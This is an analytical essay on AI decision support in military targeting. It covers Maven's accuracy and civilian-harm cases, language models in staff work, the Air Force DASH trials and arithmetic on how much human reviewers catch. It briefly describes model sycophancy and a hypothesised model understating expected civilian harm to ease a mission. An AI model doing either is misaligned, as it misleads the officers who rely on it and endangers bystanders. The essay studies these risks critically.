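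A drone watching one valley misses what happens in another. If one truck an hour passes through each of two valleys, and a drone spends nine hours over the first and one over the second, the map will show nine trucks in the first and one in the second. Software that sends drones to the places with the most sightings will choose the first valley again the next day, and the gap will grow. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), Danielle Ensign and colleagues showed mathematically that software can send police back to the same districts in this way regardless of the true crime rate. Dividing sightings by hours of observation would correct the error in the two valleys, but this requires the system to record where nobody looked.

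That was difficult for the soldiers in the 2013 interviews, who had no single display showing where all the air and ground sensors were. A shared map like Maven's could make such gaps easier to see. Better software would not make the drones quieter, though, and some were so loud that the soldiers called them "flying lawnmowers". If people hide or drive away when they hear one, extra surveillance could cause behaviour that looks suspicious.

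An analyst's own habits can create a similar loop. The National Academies' *A Decadal Survey of the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (2019) describes a possible future system that learns from an analyst's searches, selects material to match and adjusts its choices to the analyst's ratings. An analyst who suspected a depot would then receive more and more material about it. The system would also include functions that could counteract this, such as searching for evidence against a favoured hypothesis and pointing out information that fits no existing model. Whether the system narrowed or widened the analyst's view would depend on which functions the analyst used.

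The tasking loop is an inference from how such tools work, not a measured effect. To measure it in a real campaign, researchers would need the sensor schedules as well as the detections.

### Accuracy in the field and confidence on the screen

The loop does more damage when the first flag is often wrong. In 2024 the journalist Katrina Manson, citing Pentagon data, reported for Bloomberg that human analysts correctly identified objects such as tanks about 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent. In poor conditions, Maven's figure fell below 30 per cent. According to Manson's later book, as relayed by Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), the first generation of Maven's models did worse, with figures below 30 per cent in new terrain with uncertain conditions and at times below 10 per cent.

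Comparing the analysts' 84 per cent with the model's 60 per cent can mislead in either direction. If analysts have time for only a tenth of the video, they will identify about eight of every 100 tanks in it, while a model that examines all of it will identify 60, which is a strong argument for using the model. But the 60 per cent figure does not show how many other things the model labels as tanks. The comparison also treats the analyst and the model as alternatives, whereas in practice they work together. Their joint accuracy could be higher than either figure, or lower than the analyst's own if the boxes distract or mislead.

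A model's confidence scores may not match its accuracy. The scores are well calibrated if about 90 in 100 of the detections marked 90 per cent are right. In December 2021 Defense One reported that Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, had described an experimental tool for recognising missiles. The tool had learned from images that one sensor took at an oblique angle. When the Air Force gave it images from another sensor, which looked almost straight down, it was right about 25 per cent of the time but reported 90 per cent confidence. An analyst who trusted the score would expect about one detection in ten to be wrong, but seven or eight would be.

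This was an official's anecdote about an experimental tool, and no published test supports it. Still, it suggests why a doubtful detection can be hard to check. Using a different sensor from a different angle gives a more independent view, but the new images may be unlike those the model learned from, and its confidence score may not fall, leaving the analyst without a warning.

Computer vision has improved since these reports, so they are a poor guide to how accurate Maven's current models are. But they suggest that operators need more than an average accuracy figure or a confidence score to judge how much to rely on the models.

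### Barisha and Somalia

In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance was on the compound. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, reports that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. The attack killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who later told the American broadcaster NPR that they were on their way home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

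Maven's part in the strike became public only in 2026, in Manson's book. If the account is right, the tool let the Americans see more, and without it the vehicle might have driven on. Whether the tool distorted anyone's judgement is much less clear. A detection indicates that a vehicle is there, but someone still had to conclude, in the middle of a raid, that it was a threat. There is no public record of what the screen showed or what else the commander knew. The commander might have ordered the same attack if a person had spotted the vehicle.

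Airwars describes American strikes in Iraq in February 2024 as the first individual strikes that the US military publicly linked to Maven. The chief technology officer of US Central Command said that computer vision had helped to identify possible threats. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The casualty does not establish that the software misidentified anything, since an attack on a correctly identified target can also kill a bystander.

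Shabibi's investigation also looks for an effect across many strikes. Maven arrived at an American special forces base in Somalia in December 2017, according to Manson. Airwars, which compiles reports of alleged American strikes there, compared the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. The figures in the first three rows below come from Bot Mutiny, and the last row is calculated from them.

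| Somalia | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The minimum count of civilian deaths roughly tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher death rate per strike accounts for the other 19. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but this could be chance, because only about nine of the earlier strikes (one in seven) harmed civilians.

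The counts are also in dispute. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command had acknowledged two civilian casualties from more than a decade of air strikes and raids in Somalia. But the command's internal documents listed seven reports from the first half of 2019 alone, alleging that American and allied attacks had killed or wounded at least 18 civilians. The official count therefore looks too low to check Airwars's figures against.

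A change in the rules is the main reason it is hard to blame Maven. In March 2017, nine months before Maven, President Trump designated parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, American forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would not harm civilians. Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019) describes a dramatic increase in reported air strikes after the designation. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike.

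Maven may still have contributed, since it was meant to help the military find more targets and strike them faster. Its first models were trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, so the very low accuracy figures for new terrain may not apply there. But the number of strikes that used Maven is classified, and according to the investigation, it is "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role across enough cases. A fair test would compare strikes with and without Maven under the same rules.

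Shabibi's narrower conclusion, that there is no evidence Maven reduced civilian harm, is better supported. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. The Somalia figures are not evidence for that claim, but they don't rule it out, because the looser rules could have hidden an improvement.

### Kabul, August 2021

People can form a false picture of events from surveillance even without an AI model. On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Three days earlier, a suicide bombing at the airport had killed 13 American service members and many more Afghans, and American forces had intelligence that another attack might involve a white Toyota Corolla. Drone crews followed such a car for about eight hours. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The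 people watching mistook his ordinary errands for preparations for an attack, and water containers for explosives.

The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, attributed the strike to execution errors, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. He did not blame an AI tool, but the error developed much as it would in the tasking loop. A tip led to cameras being pointed at one car, the cameras recorded hours of footage of it, and each ambiguous stop seemed to support the tip. Officials took a second explosion after the missile hit as a sign that the car had carried a bomb, though the military later thought a propane tank was the more likely cause.

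Critics of tools like Maven therefore need to compare them with the mistakes people make unaided. Said found that the video showed a child at the compound about two minutes before the strike, though the child was easy to miss. A model that drew boxes around people might have drawn the crew's attention to the child in time, but one that drew them only around vehicles could have kept the crew's attention on the car and made the child even easier to miss.

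## Do language models affect military reasoning differently?

Language models could affect military reasoning more deeply than a detector or a ranked list does. When software draws a box around a car in drone video, the crew can still see what is inside and outside the box. A language model's summary replaces the reports it condenses, so a reader who doubts it has to go back and open them. Language models also produce explanations and arguments that officers used to write themselves, such as why an enemy brigade is moving or why one plan is better than another. But most of the evidence for this deeper effect comes from civilians, and the US Air Force's widely reported trials focused more on the plans than on the people using the software.

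### What staffs use them for

American personnel mainly use language models through GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform that opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and Grok in August 2026. In September James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defense, said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the platform and that about half a million used generative AI nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). The same week, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a one-week count higher than Mazol's total to date. Mazol was probably repeating an older count, because the Pentagon had already given the 1.7 million figure on 31 August (Fortune, 2026).

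Much of the Pentagon's use of its AI platform is for office work. The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* mentions tasks such as job descriptions and reports for Congress. In June, the Pentagon moved GAMECHANGER, its search tool for policy documents, onto the platform.

Use in intelligence and operations is harder to count. The Army's CamoGPT can process classified information on the Secret-level network, according to SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced that eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, would help put AI on Secret and more restricted networks to combine data and support decisions. Language models already work inside Maven. During the strikes on Iran, US Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle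 scenarios", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*

User numbers don't measure quality. Fortune wrote in June that it was still unclear whether the work was any good. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* found little evidence that the Pentagon monitors the tools' effects on users. It also reported that one Anthropic official worried most that the company had not validated Claude for compiling target lists.

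### How text differs from a detection box

An object detector attaches a confidence score to each box it draws, though the score may be badly calibrated. A language model's sentence, such as "The brigade is preparing to cross the river", can read equally well whether it rests on three reports that agree or on a guess. The model can add "probably", but that word is also generated text and may not match how often the model is right.

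The evidence that fluent answers discourage doubt comes from civilian studies. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found this effect even when the advice was wrong and participants had an incentive to be accurate. A military staff affected in the same way would list fewer open questions in its assessments. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment with 900 participants and 600 debates, in which GPT-4 was more persuasive on political topics than human debaters when it had personal information about its opponents. The experiment measured changes of opinion, though, not whether people accepted errors.

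Summaries can remove the evidence that would have made a reader doubt them. Suppose a report cites one villager who said a rocket battery was in an orchard on Monday. If the summary reads "a rocket battery is in the orchard", it omits the date and the single source, and even a careful reader can't recover them from it. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared scientific abstracts with 4,300 model-written summaries of them. The summaries had about twice the odds of stating a general conclusion without the limits of the original finding. This is good evidence of a tendency, but it is civilian and concerns models from early 2025 or before. Staff officers also drop caveats when they shorten a report for a general, so the study doesn't show that a model would do worse.

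Unlike a detector, which draws the same boxes on an image for every user, a language model gives answers that depend on the question. An analyst who asks for signs that a depot is active will get signs of activity. The same is true of any search, but language models also tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. According to Washington Technology, a Princeton paper from February 2026 found that a popular chatbot's default behaviour affected people much as confirming evidence does, "increasing confidence but bringing them no closer to the truth".

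In the military case, this concern is still theoretical. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, suggests that a model might understate expected civilian harm when an accurate estimate would complicate the mission, but it presents this as a possible failure, not a documented one. The Kabul strike suggests how it could happen. The crew already believed they were following a bomber, so a model working from their notes would have started from their interpretation of each stop.

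If many staffs use one model, their plans may converge. Those plans could then share the same weakness, and an enemy with a similar model might anticipate them. Washington Technology reports that an Air Force Research Laboratory paper warned that language models could make their users' thinking more uniform. Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist who helped write it, fears that experienced analysts will give up the intuitive methods that help them spot rare exceptions. Applying these concerns to military staffs is also an inference, and the effect may be weaker on GenAI.mil because it offers three models.

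One older military experiment is somewhat reassuring. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (2016) describes two teams of eight Army officers at Fort Leavenworth, one planning by hand and the other with software that included a planning program called CADET. The experimenters saw no sign that the software encouraged a "cookbook approach", and thought it might encourage ingenuity by letting planners explore more options. But CADET was not a language model, and only one team used the software, so the experiment cannot show whether many teams using it would produce similar plans.

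### Checking, memory and critical thinking

Recent civilian experiments have tested whether people notice a language model's mistakes. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), 77 people solved a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip with a model that researchers set up to give plausible false information. The article task contained 11 planted errors. In one, the model stated that sneezing flushes out cells, where the article had "particulates". The researchers counted the errors that appeared in participants' summaries.

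People who let few errors through first made sure they understood the task, then went through the material in fine detail. Those who let many through tended to skip that step and copy whole paragraphs, and sometimes accepted false statements they had hesitated over. An officer with ten minutes to brief a commander might well do the same. But careless readers may be careless with any source, and everyone in the article task had the model, so the result doesn't show that they would have done better without it. The researchers had also told the model to stand by its errors when challenged, which an ordinary model might not do.

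*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) used a task closer to staff work, because its 214 participants checked plans and drafts that an AI had written. Three of the five projects contained planted errors, and participants generally judged these less accurately than the two sound ones, so they were more likely to accept a faulty draft than to find fault with a sound one. But the task was civilian writing, and none of the participants had an officer's training in the subject.

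The evidence on memory and critical thinking is less direct. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which the MIT Media Lab recorded students' brain activity and linked AI use to poorer memory. It also cites research in which people with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking. An officer who can't remember the reasoning behind an assessment will find it harder to revise when the situation changes. But lower brain activity may only mean that a task took less effort, and the link between confidence in AI and critical thinking is a correlation. Washington Technology also reports a Wharton study in which people relied on a model's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender".

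There is little comparable research on soldiers. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) argues that time pressure, heavy mental load and high stakes make over-reliance worse in military settings. But it tests how language models behave, and relies on earlier research for their effect on officers. In *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (2026), three Brazilian fighter pilots rated three models' answers to five questions based on a public manual of air combat. The models' average ratings on the advantage of flying as a pair were between 4.0 and 4.7 out of 5. With only three raters, a one-point change in one pilot's rating would move an average by a third of a point. The ratings also don't show whether a pilot using the system would catch a wrong answer.

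### The Air Force's battle-plan experiments

The largest published military comparisons come from the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of US Air Force experiments in Las Vegas. Companies and a military software team build planning tools, and battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces, work on simulated combat problems with and without the tools. Deb Henley of Air Force public affairs wrote the official accounts: *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) on the first experiment, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* on the second, and *Human-machine teaming in battle management* on the third. Major General Robert Claude gave reporters the DASH 2 times shown in the table.

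| Experiment | Task | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Decide which actions are possible and permissible against an object | Teams with tools decided seven times faster | Machine errors on par with human errors |
| DASH 2, summer 2025 | Match a weapon to a target | People: 3 options in about 16 minutes. AI: 10 in about 8 seconds | Accuracy on par with people |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Produce a full course of action | People: about 19 minutes. AI: under 1 minute | People: 48% viable. Best AI tool: 97% |

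The DASH 3 result compares the best tool with typical human performance, and the official account gives no scores for the other tools. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that the Air Force itself evaluated the plans. Neither that article nor the official account names the judges, gives their criteria or states whether they knew which plans came from software.

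An experiment from the early 2000s supports a smaller claim than the Air Force's but had a stronger design. *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* (2016) reports that nine serving officers, mostly colonels and lieutenant colonels, graded brigade plans from CADET and from human staffs. The researchers gave all the plans the same visual style and assigned them to the officers at random. The grades were essentially the same, although CADET's plans took about 20 minutes and the staffs' about 16 person-hours.

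Colonel John Ohlund, who oversaw DASH, said the organisers wanted to put the human planners under stress and gave them an hour for problems outside their normal training, such as protecting a disabled Navy vessel. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool had reformatted the spreadsheets and written guidance so that its software could use them. Ohlund also said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating a course of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

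DASH 2 provides an example of a plausible error. Claude told The War Zone, in *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, that a tool might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. Such a plan looks complete, and a reviewer has to know both the forecast and the weapon's limits to reject it. DASH 3 may not have fully tested this weakness, because the simulation could not properly include weather and staff had to add its effects by hand. The 97 per cent figure may therefore be too high for plans that depend on the weather.

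The number of options also affects the officer's role. Two companies' tools in DASH 2 each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. No commander will read 300 options, so a person or a program has to choose the few the commander sees. Many of the 300 could also be small variations on one idea, which would reduce the commander's real choice.

DASH is weaker evidence about language models in particular, because the official accounts don't identify which tools used them. Ohlund reported no hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant output, in DASH 3. The published results don't show how often battle managers accepted a bad plan or rejected a good one. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3, called some of the output "about 80% solutions" and said working with it had increased her trust. Her trust could be calibrated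 reliance or the start of automation bias, depending on whether she could tell what was wrong with the output.

Later trials have not settled this. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* describes a May 2026 experiment in which the Air Force combined the three tasks. The operators also served as "expert evaluators" while the developers sat behind them. One captain said the team could finish five or six taskings in the time it had needed for one. Ohlund told DefenseScoop, in *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, that data analysis was still under way. The official account of the latest DASH, Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, gives no figures for speed or quality.

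### Can a model improve a staff's judgement?

The case for these tools is best supported where a staff has too much to read or remember. In DASH 3, the human planners had about 20 pages to read beforehand, and under pressure they often forgot or misremembered what was in them. The best tools retained all of it. A headquarters at war receives far more than 20 pages, so a model that goes through every report could find the one that contradicts the plan.

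The contradictory report may still not reach the officer, because summaries tend to leave out limits. Links to the original reports could help. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim and Vaughan (2025) varied whether a model's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it had clickable sources. Explanations did more than sources to make people accept correct answers, but sources also made them less likely to accept wrong ones. The participants were civilians answering questions, and an officer short of time may not open the links.

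An officer can also ask a model for the strongest case against a plan, without having to contradict a superior or wait for a colleague. The Princeton finding doesn't rule this out, because it concerned a chatbot's default behaviour, not its behaviour when told to disagree. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* cites research in which conversations with AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, so models can correct mistaken beliefs as well as reinforce them.

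In the conspiracy research, however, the beliefs to argue against were known in advance. A military staff doesn't know which of its beliefs are wrong, and a model asked for objections can write a fluent one against a sound plan as easily as against a bad one. An officer who is already certain may never ask for objections. DASH did not measure whether battle managers could tell a good objection from one that only sounded good.

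## How many machine errors can a human reviewer catch?

A human check helps only as far as the reviewer can tell a wrong recommendation from a right one. Its effect also depends on the base rate, which the reviewer may not know. Simple arithmetic shows how much a reviewer can achieve, and how quickly that benefit shrinks when time is short or the reviewer has no information beyond what the machine used.

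### Ten thousand people, one hundred targets

Software can flag only a small share of non-targets and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. In a hypothetical case, software screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 are lawful targets. It flags 90 per cent of the targets and 2 per cent of everyone else. Its list therefore contains 90 targets and 198 other people (2 per cent of 9,900), so only 31 per cent of the flags are correct.

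A reviewer now goes through all 288 names and keeps 95 per cent of the right ones. The result depends on how many of the wrong ones the reviewer rejects.

| Wrong flags rejected | Right names approved | Wrong names approved | Share of approvals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no review) | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| A fifth | 86 | 158 | 35% |
| Half | 86 | 99 | 46% |
| 95 per cent | 86 | 10 | 90% |

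A reviewer who rejects half of the software's wrong flags spares 99 people but misses four or five targets. Most of the people on the approved list still should not be there. For nine in ten approvals to be correct, the reviewer would have to catch 95 per cent of the wrong flags.

Few studies of human checking report anything close to that. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which physicians reviewed patient messages drafted by AI and caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors. A reviewer who caught that share would bring the list to between 37 and 39 per cent. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested people on the lists of similar faces that a program produces when it screens passport applications. Participants made errors on more than half of the adult faces, and passport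 officers who used the program every day did no better than students. Neither study tested targeting, but the results suggest that it is not pessimistic to assume a reviewer rejects half the wrong flags.

The base rate matters as much as the reviewer. If 1,000 of the 10,000 people were targets, the same software would flag 900 people correctly and 180 wrongly, so 83 per cent of its flags would be right before anyone checked them. Staff who had learned to trust the software in this population would be badly misled in the first one.

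People can overlook this kind of reasoning even when the numbers are glaring. Kahn and colleagues describe how a faulty non-AI accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 British Post Office branch managers. Those who relied on the system found it easier to believe that hundreds of managers were thieves than that the software was wrong.

### The price of a careful check

Reviewing 1,000 proposed targets in a day would take 500 hours of work at 30 minutes each, or about 42 people on 12-hour shifts, but three people could do it at two minutes each. To reach the thousand decisions an hour it hopes for, the Army would need 500 reviewers working at once if each decision took half an hour.

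A staff could compromise by spending two minutes on every target and another 30 on each of the 200 most doubtful ones. That would take about 133 hours of work, or 11 people. But the staff would have to pick out the doubtful cases during the quick look, so a convincing error would not get the longer review.

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a study of policing, argues that errors are harder to catch when software does the analysis itself. To find an error, the reviewer must already know the correct analysis or work it out independently, so a real check uses up the time the software was meant to save. This is somewhat overstated, because one fact can refute a long argument. For example, a hospital record showing that a man was in surgery on Tuesday disproves a claim that he fired a rocket that day, and the reviewer doesn't have to redo the analysis. But the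 reviewer must think to look for the record, and failing to find one doesn't confirm the claim.

More time also helps only if the reviewer can use it to look again. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. Participants judged whether each pair showed the same person, then saw the verdict of a simulated face recognition program and gave a final answer. They knew that the program was right 92.3 per cent of the time. It helped them most when they had seen the faces for only two seconds, but even with its help they scored below the program alone. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell at all three durations. However, the faces disappeared before the verdict came, so participants could not recheck them, whereas a targeting officer with an open file could.

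### When the reviewer reads the same file

Reviewers can't catch an error by spending more time on a record that contains no evidence of it. Suppose that 80 of the 198 wrong flags come from outdated records, such as one that lists a phone number under a fighter who has since sold the phone. The reviewer opens the record, sees the fighter's name beside the number and agrees with the software, because the record looks the same as it would if the fighter still had the phone.

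This limits how accurate the review can be. A reviewer who read the files perfectly would reject the other 118 wrong flags and keep all 90 right ones, but only 53 per cent of the approvals would be right. A fresh source that exposed half of the outdated records would raise the figure to 69 per cent. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) makes the general point that a person overseeing a system needs signs of trouble that are accessible, observable and timely. Probasco and colleagues want commanders to ask how a system collects its data and how often the data are updated.

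Adding a second reviewer does not solve the problem if that reviewer can already see the first answer. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar two faces were after showing them an earlier decision about the pair. That decision swayed the ratings equally whether it was labelled as a computer's or a person's.

Even people who never see the machine's answer may repeat its mistakes, because some cases are hard for both. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of using AI on ten datasets, from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting faked videos. In the usual method, a person made the decision after receiving the AI's advice. In the alternative, a person and the AI judged each case separately, and a second person who had not seen the AI's answer settled any disagreement. When the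 first person was right and the AI was wrong, the second person sided with the AI 53 per cent of the time. This would have happened much less often if people's errors were unrelated to the AI's.

The separate judgements were still about 4.5 percentage points more accurate on average than the usual method of giving people the AI's advice, although they required a second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases. They did better because people who had disagreed with correct advice adopted it only 34 per cent of the time. People were much better at resisting wrong advice, keeping their own correct answer in 80 per cent of such cases. When the AI was wrong, the separate judgements were about 12 points less accurate than the usual method. A hospital might accept that for better results overall, but a targeting staff might not, because approving a wrong target can kill a bystander and average accuracy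 gives that error the same weight as missing a fighter.

### Sensitivity and threshold

Two reviewers can approve different numbers of targets because one is better at telling correct flags from incorrect ones, or because one demands more evidence. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, separates these two causes. Sensitivity is the ability to tell a signal from noise, and the response threshold is the amount of evidence a person requires before saying yes.

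Both are calculated from two proportions. The reviewer approves a share of the correct flags, called the hit rate, H, and a share of the wrong flags, called the false-alarm rate, F. The function z converts a proportion into a distance, in standard deviations, from the middle of a bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 95 per cent becomes 1.64.

Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Threshold: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

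A d′ of 0 means the reviewer is guessing. A negative c means the reviewer is inclined to approve flags, and a positive c means the reviewer is cautious about approving them. A reviewer who approves 95 per cent of correct flags and rejects half of the wrong ones has a d′ of 1.64. A reviewer who approves the same share of correct flags but rejects only a fifth of the wrong ones has a d′ of 0.80.

Now hold the better reviewer's sensitivity at 1.64 and change only the threshold.

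| Threshold (c) | Right names approved | Wrong names approved | Share of approvals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.50 | 89 | 149 | 37% |
| −0.82 | 86 | 99 | 46% |
| −0.02 | 72 | 42 | 63% |
| 0.82 | 45 | 10 | 82% |

The reviewer is equally good at telling real targets from wrong names in every row. A stricter reviewer approves far fewer wrong names but rejects more real targets. A commander can get a longer list by making the same reviewer more lenient.

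The right threshold depends on the base rate and on how bad each kind of mistake is. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the standard formula to people checking AI's work. Adapted to targeting, the formula sets the threshold by multiplying the odds that a person is not a target by how many times worse a wrongful approval is than a missed target. Suppose it is ten times worse (an arbitrary figure). For someone picked at random from the 10,000, the odds are 99 to 1, so the evidence against them would have to be 990 times as likely to come from a target as from a bystander. For someone the software has flagged, the odds are 2.2 to 1, so the evidence need only be 22 times as likely.

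A flag is itself evidence, so a reviewer can sensibly ask for less further evidence after seeing one. The reviewer goes wrong by lowering the threshold more than the flag justifies, or by double-counting evidence that the software has already used, such as the Tornado's missing transponder reply.

Experiments suggest that advice can change how much evidence people require for a judgement without making them more perceptive. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked alone, some received recommendations from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time, and others could explore the evidence without a recommendation. Overall accuracy and sensitivity (the ability to distinguish sets with the theme from sets without it) did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who received recommendations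 required less evidence to say that the theme was present, while those who only explored the evidence required about as much as people working alone. Knowing more about the task improved sensitivity but did not protect people from this effect of the recommendations.

The shift was modest, though. People working alone were very cautious, with a c of about 1.2. Recommendations lowered c by 0.2 to 0.3, so people remained cautious. The participants were also members of the public solving word puzzles, so the finding about knowledge is a weak guide to how trained analysts would behave.

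Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, found something similar with faces. Londoners who saw only a program's verdict of "match" or "mismatch" were as accurate as those who saw its similarity score, but they leaned more towards "match" and were overconfident about difficult pairs. The program made no mistakes on these faces, so the experiment could not test whether people would catch its errors. In earlier work that the paper cites, participants missed nearly half of the mismatches when a tenth of the pairs showed two different people, but only a quarter when half the pairs did. Reviewers of a very accurate tool could face the same difficulty, because its errors would be rare.

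### How much of the decision is the reviewer's?

Signal detection theory measures how well a reviewer tells signal from noise, but not how much difference the reviewer makes to the final decisions. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes using entropy to measure that difference. Entropy is the uncertainty about a result before one learns it, measured in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. A coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 has an entropy of 0.08 bits, because one can nearly always guess the result.

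In the simple case where a machine classifies something and a person then decides, the formula is:

Human share = H(X | Y) / H(X)

Here H means entropy, not the hit rate. X is the person's decision and Y is the machine's classification. H(X) is the uncertainty about the decision, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the classification. The human share is 0 if the classification always predicts the decision and 1 if it doesn't help predict it at all.

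Suppose a machine recommends striking 50 of 100 objects and sparing the other 50. An officer approves strikes on 45 of the first group and five of the second. The officer has approved half of all the cases, so H(X), the uncertainty about the officer's decision, is one bit. Anyone who knows the recommendation can predict the decision nine times in ten, which reduces the uncertainty to −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or 0.47 bits. The human share is the remaining uncertainty divided by H(X), which is 47 per cent.

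That figure is surprisingly high for an officer who departs from the machine once in ten cases. It would be the same whether those departures were all corrections or all mistakes, and an officer who tossed a coin for every case would score 100 per cent. The measure describes influence, so it is useful only alongside a measure of accuracy.

In the invented screening of 10,000 people, the reviewer who rejects half the wrong flags has a share of about 20 per cent, and the reviewer who rejects a fifth of them has a share of about 11 per cent. Both shares are low mainly because the software alone determined the outcome for the 9,712 people it did not flag.

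Douer and Meyer applied the model to a simplified weapon whose operator could authorise or refuse each engagement. They assumed that the operator was perfectly rational, knew how good the machine was and valued each outcome as the machine's designers did. The human share fell below 20 per cent once the machine's sensitivity was more than double the operator's, and was close to zero once it was triple. They concluded that requiring a human in the loop does not ensure that the human has much influence. The share rose if the designers' priorities differed greatly from the operator's, because a rational operator would then rely less on the machine.

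The model also assumed that the operator and the machine observed unrelated properties of the object. For example, one might observe its appearance and the other its electronic emissions. A reviewer who reads the machine's file has no separate information, so the model would probably overstate what that person can contribute.

### Predicted, actual and felt contribution

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compared real people with the model's rational operator. In a simulated factory job, 60 students judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective, while a red or green light showed the machine's classification. Half of the students had a harder version of the task, and everyone worked with both a weak and a strong machine. In the table, "weak" means a d′ of 1 and "strong" means a d′ of 2.3.

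| Student | Machine | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% |

The predictions were fairly close except when weak students had a strong machine. These students overrated their ability and contributed far more than they should have. Their combined sensitivity was 2.0, so they would have done better to follow the light. A second experiment with 30 students gave nearly the same result, with a human contribution of 43 per cent against a predicted 12. This is algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, and it shows that a larger human contribution can make decisions worse. But the students learned after every trial whether they had been right, whereas a targeting officer may never find out and could come to trust or distrust a tool for much worse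 reasons.

When Douer and Meyer compared group averages, the students' sense of their own contribution matched their measured share well. But it depended more on how good they thought the machine was than on what they had actually contributed. An officer who overrates a tool might therefore feel less involved in a decision than they actually were. The questions were mostly about how far the students had relied on the machine, not whether they would feel guilty about a mistake, so the answers are only indirect evidence for the "moral buffer".

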